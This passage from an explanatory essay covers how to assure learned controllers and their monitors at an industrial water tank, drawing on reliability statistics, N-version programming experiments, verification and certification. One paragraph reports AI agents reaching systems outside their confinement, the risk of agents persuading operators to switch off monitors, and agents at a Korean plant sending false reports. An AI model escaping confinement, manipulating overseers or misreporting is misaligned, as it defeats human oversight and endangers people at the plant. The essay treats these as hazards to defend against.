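The owner could instead argue that the training process has always produced good controllers. Littlewood and Strigini consider this kind of argument as well. If a process has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is

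(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

After ten good versions of the tank's controller, the eleventh has a 1 in 12 chance of being bad. With monthly updates, the owner should therefore expect one bad version in the coming year. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the first ten versions are known to be good, which would have taken decades of operation for each. An owner who wants the controller's operating record to count as evidence should freeze the weights and change them only for a good reason.

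### Hazards and paths

Nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete, but two teams working separately can estimate how many they have missed. Suppose one team lists 20 hazards at the tank, the other lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 60 per cent of the first team's hazards. If it also found 60 per cent of all hazards, there are 25 in total, and since the two lists contain 23 between them, neither team found the other two.

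This estimate is probably too low because it assumes that the two teams find hazards independently. A hazard that is hard to imagine is likely to be missing from both lists. The owner can reduce the problem by initially restricting the controller to the levels and valve movements that occurred under the old controller. Years of operation are reasonable evidence that these cause no serious unlisted harm.

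The premise that the controller can reach the valve only through the command link is easier to test when the controller outputs a single number. An engineer can trace the cables, list the accounts on each machine, disconnect the command link, and try to move the valve from the controller's computer. If the valve moves, another path exists. The owner has to repeat the inspection whenever somebody adds a device or opens a remote connection, because the earlier evidence is then out of date.

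A language-model agent with tools is harder to confine because it can search for ways out itself. In 2026, AI developers reported that their agents had reached systems outside their intended confinement. An agent that can message operators may also persuade one of them to switch off the monitor or enter a command by hand, and the agents at the Korean air-handling plant sent false reports without any attacker prompting them. The owner should therefore require a reason that staff can check on other instruments before anyone follows an agent's advice to bypass a limit.

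### The check and the plant's model

The tank's more detailed monitor checks the level reading, the present valve opening and the requested opening against a fixed formula. With the level in steps of 1 mm and the openings in steps of 1 per cent, there are about 41 million combinations. A computer can try them all in minutes and compare each result with a separate calculation. If they all match, that is strong evidence that the program implements the formula, as long as it keeps no memory between decisions.

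A monitor that simulates whole plans has too many possible inputs to check them all, so it needs a mathematical proof. Littlewood and Strigini describe two weaknesses of proofs. The people or programs that produce a proof can make mistakes, although better techniques should make these rarer. More fundamentally, a proof applies to a formal description rather than to the real product. In 1993 they knew of no practical software problem simple enough for a proof to give almost complete assurance. The proof of the seL4 kernel is a considerable advance, but its long list of conditions shows that the second weakness remains.

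A program can also correctly implement a formula that is wrong. Suppose a new supply pump raises the maximum inflow from 0.05 to 0.06 cubic metres a second. The exhaustive test still passes, but in the worst case the level now rises by 0.12 m instead of 0.10 m before the valve closes, and reaches 3.82 m.

The PLC can look for this kind of error while the plant runs. According to the model, the level rises by at most 0.30 m in one minute, and sensor error could make that look like 0.36 m. A larger reading means the model or the sensor is wrong, and the PLC can take the learned controller out of service. The test detects nothing while the inlet stays nearly shut. It would also miss the new pump, whose extra flow is just within the allowance for sensor error, so the owner would still have to measure the flow after replacing the pump.

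### Do the controller and its check fail together?

N-version programming is a way to tolerate software design faults. Several teams separately write programs from the same requirements, all the programs run on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, two will rarely be wrong at once.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested in 1986 whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the task with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all the programs on one million further cases and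 compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right in more than 99 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, when about 127 would be expected if they failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programmers at both universities made some of the same mistakes. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding then produced wrong answers in borderline cases. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

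Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other applications, and said it did not make N-version programming useless. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and the two researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. The 48 accepted programs were written in three programming languages by models from different suppliers. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but with independent failures the average would have been below one.

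Ron and colleagues trace many shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the requirements, but Knight and Leveson, who had corrected their requirements after an earlier study, did not think that ambiguity explained the shared faults in their experiment. Another 2026 paper, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, proposes a way to measure dependence between generated programs and applies it to twelve models and 224 problems.

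Programs can fail together even if their designers share nothing but the task. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one program suggests that the input is hard. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and no others. Each then fails on 1 input in 1,000, so if their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on 1 in a million. If their failures are independent only among the hard inputs, both fail on 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times more often.

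A monitor built from the same simulator as the controller shares the simulator's errors as well as the difficulty of the task. Suppose the simulator gives the tank a horizontal area of 10 square metres at every height, but the real tank narrows to 4 square metres above 3.5 m. With the inlet fully open and the outlet shut, the real level above that height rises by 12.5 mm a second instead of 5 mm. The controller has learned that fully opening the inlet at 3.65 m is harmless, and the monitor allows it because its switching level comes from the same simulator. The level could then rise from 3.70 m to 3.95 m before the valve has closed, which would take it past the trip at 3.9 m.

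The same drawing may have misled the trip's designers. If the inlet valve jams open and the second valve takes 20 seconds to close, the simulator predicts that the water will rise another 5 cm after the trip acts, but in the real tank it rises 12.5 cm and overflows. A common-cause study that looks for shared sensors, power supplies or networks would miss this error. An engineer could find it by filling the real tank at a measured rate and timing the rise, which would give the monitor's team a figure independent of the simulator.

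Testing the controller and the monitor together for a year would not show that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli give an example in which three programs each fail once in 10,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. Anyone who then assumed independence would estimate 3 joint failures in 100 million hours, when the actual number would be about 1,000.

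### When one part may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, offer a way to reduce this problem. They consider a system with two channels, or parts that can each do the job. One is complex, and engineers claim only that it is fairly reliable. The other is so simple, and engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may plausibly contain no faults at all. As Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, summarise the result,

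chance that both fail ≤ chance that the complex channel fails × chance that the simple channel is not perfect.

This multiplication avoids the problem of hard inputs, because no input makes a perfect program fail. Zhao and colleagues note that some dependence remains in the assessor's beliefs. For example, if both estimates rely on the same simulator, an error in it would make both too optimistic. The formula also covers only design faults, so an engineer must account for worn valves and broken sensors separately.

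The same reasoning shows the value of evidence about the learned controller. Suppose the controller would overfill the tank four times a year without a monitor. The owner thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that the monitor has a design fault, and assumes that a faulty monitor would stop nothing. The expected number of control failures from this source is 4 × 1/20 = 0.2 a year, but the tank's risk calculation already includes 0.1 from other causes and has room for only another 0.1.

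The owner could simplify the monitor and analyse it further until the chance of a fault is 1 in 40, or show that the controller alone would overfill the tank at most twice a year. Showing this with 99 per cent confidence takes about 2.3 years in which the monitor never has to step in, which is long but much less than 53 years. Evidence about a controller is therefore useful when a good check is also in place, though it could never replace the check.

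### What partial inspection adds

Neural-network verification uses mathematics to bound a network's output over a whole range of inputs. A tiny example shows how it works and why it becomes expensive. Suppose a network has two units, where *L* is the level in metres:

*a* = max(0, 3.9 − *L*) and *b* = max(0, 3.8 − *L*).

The controller requests a valve opening of 5*a* − 4*b*, where *a* and *b* are the outputs of two units and 1 means fully open. The engineer wants to know the largest opening the controller can request when the level is between 3.7 and 3.8 m. A simple verifier finds the range of each output, which is 0.1 to 0.2 for *a* and 0 to 0.1 for *b*. It then combines the largest *a* with the smallest *b* and gets 5 × 0.2 − 4 × 0 = 1, a fully open valve. This bound is too high because no level produces both of those values. Dividing the range of levels into smaller pieces gives a tighter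 bound.

| Pieces | Largest opening the verifier cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 10 | 64% |
| Exact answer | 60% |

Ten pieces are enough here, but ten pieces for each input would make 100 combinations with two inputs and 10 billion with ten. Better verifiers track how the units depend on each other and need fewer pieces, but the worst case still grows very fast with the size of the network. Zheng and colleagues write that formal verification faces "severe scalability and specification challenges" when applied directly to large foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most language-model agents. Specification is a challenge because someone has to define a correct output. For the tank, the definition is a maximum opening for each level, but correct output is much harder to define for an agent that reads maintenance notes and chooses actions.

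For a small controller, a computer can repeat a proof after every retraining, perhaps within minutes, whereas the count of failure-free operating hours starts again from zero. The owner could reject any new version that fails the proof. However, the proof supports only the property that the engineer chose, so the tank's controller might satisfy a limit on its openings and still cut off the town's water.

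Interpretability research studies how a network arrives at its output. At the tank, it might show whether the controller closes the valve because the level is high or because the outflow is low, two rules that can fit the same training records. An engineer could vary each input separately and trace which units respond. If the controller ignores the level when the tank is nearly full, the owner should reject it. Finding that it does respond to the level is weaker evidence, because it may follow a different rule in states that nobody examined. The parentheses experiment does not remove this doubt, because its predictions relied on comparing many similar networks. For now, the owner can use interpretability to choose better tests, but should not lower the calculated risk because of it.

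Statistical certification also treats the controller as a black box but chooses its tests more carefully. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding whether an owner should put a trained controller into operation. The owner first writes a "contract" that specifies the conditions the controller must handle, the share of simulated runs that may fail (5 per cent in the paper's tests) and the conventional controller that takes over if necessary. In the paper's contract, 70 per cent of the conditions are normal and 30 per cent are stressful, such as noisy sensors or delayed actuators.

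The method then simulates the controller, mostly in conditions near the border between success and failure. A small neural network uses the results to estimate how often the controller would fail under the contract. Jang and colleagues had made the same estimate for 500 other controllers whose failure rates they had measured, so they knew how far the estimates tended to fall short. The method adds a safety margin based on those errors. It approves the controller if the estimate plus the margin is at most 5 per cent, rejects it if the estimate alone exceeds 5 per cent, and otherwise leaves the plant to the conventional controller.

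They tested it on simulations of a paper machine and a chemical plant.

| | DEPLOY-RL | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|
| Approved controllers that were unsafe | 4.4% | 8.6% |
| Controllers that received a definite decision | 88.6% | 79.8% |

This is a clear improvement, but the guarantee is only that the method wrongly approves an unsafe controller in at most 10 per cent of all assessments. If the method approved half of the controllers it assessed, up to a fifth of those approved could be unsafe. The guarantee also requires that the new controller comes from the same training process as the 500 others, and that nobody picked it because it looked good.

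The simulated conditions matter even more. When the actual conditions differed from the contract by 10 per cent, the share of unsafe approvals rose from 4.4 to 7.2 per cent. With a 30 per cent difference it reached 19.4 per cent, although repeated recalibration reduced this to 9.2 per cent. Jang and colleagues say their guarantees hold only relative to the simulator. They recommend checking the simulator against the plant and first running the controller without letting it act.

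A failure rate of 5 per cent is also high for a risk calculation. A simulated run of the paper machine lasts eight hours, so an acceptable controller could fail once in 160 hours, or about 55 times a year. The chemical plant's runs last 48 hours, so its controller could fail about nine times a year. These failures are poor scores that combine broken limits, worst-case results and slow recovery, so most of them would not be accidents. But the tank's calculation assumes one control failure in ten years, and a certificate of this kind is far too weak to support that assumption. It can still help the owner reject bad controllers before the monitor has to deal with them.

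### Three positions

Researchers and practitioners draw different conclusions about what an owner should do with a controller that nobody can fully inspect.

**Containment is enough.** Mehmood and colleagues come closest to this view, since their theorem assumes nothing about the learned controller or its backup. They also suggest giving both controllers separate hardware, so that a crash cannot affect the monitor. The case for it is largely practical. Evidence about a network is expensive, has to be gathered again after each retraining and never reaches the required level, while evidence about a simple monitor stays valid as long as the monitor and plant don't change. An owner with a limited budget would do better to spend it on the monitor. This argument is persuasive for the tank, where closing the inlet stops the water from rising and the monitor fits in a few lines of code, but less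 so for a plant that cannot simply stop or whose model is uncertain.

**Containment also needs evidence about the controller.** Jang and colleagues take this approach by testing the controller before it runs and keeping a conventional one ready. Supporters can argue that every premise about the boundary is slightly doubtful, and that a better controller does less damage if one is false. A poor controller can also place too many demands on the trip even when every check works. A critic could reply that weak evidence may give false confidence. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good development record with a long failure-free test raises confidence, but not dramatically. The owner should therefore use such evidence to reject controllers or to lower an estimate slightly, not to relax the monitor after a controller passes its tests.

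Zheng and colleagues partly agree that opaque controllers should only advise. In their proposed design, foundation models help interpret sensor data and draft plans but "do not directly control" the equipment, and other software checks their outputs wherever someone can define what is correct. The same design lets a learned controller run the plant under a monitor, however, so they don't object to learned control in general. Mike Carr of Xona Systems goes further and wants a person to approve any change that AI recommends in critical infrastructure.

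This position is attractive because it removes the direct path from the controller to the plant. A person may also notice a hazard that nobody listed, such as a smell of gas or a crew working inside the tank, which a monitor with a fixed formula cannot do. But people are too slow to approve a valve command every second, and operators may come to accept whatever the controller proposes. If the controller on the ENEOS column went back to only giving advice, operators would set the valves by hand again, and the plant would lose at least some of the steam savings that Yokogawa reports.
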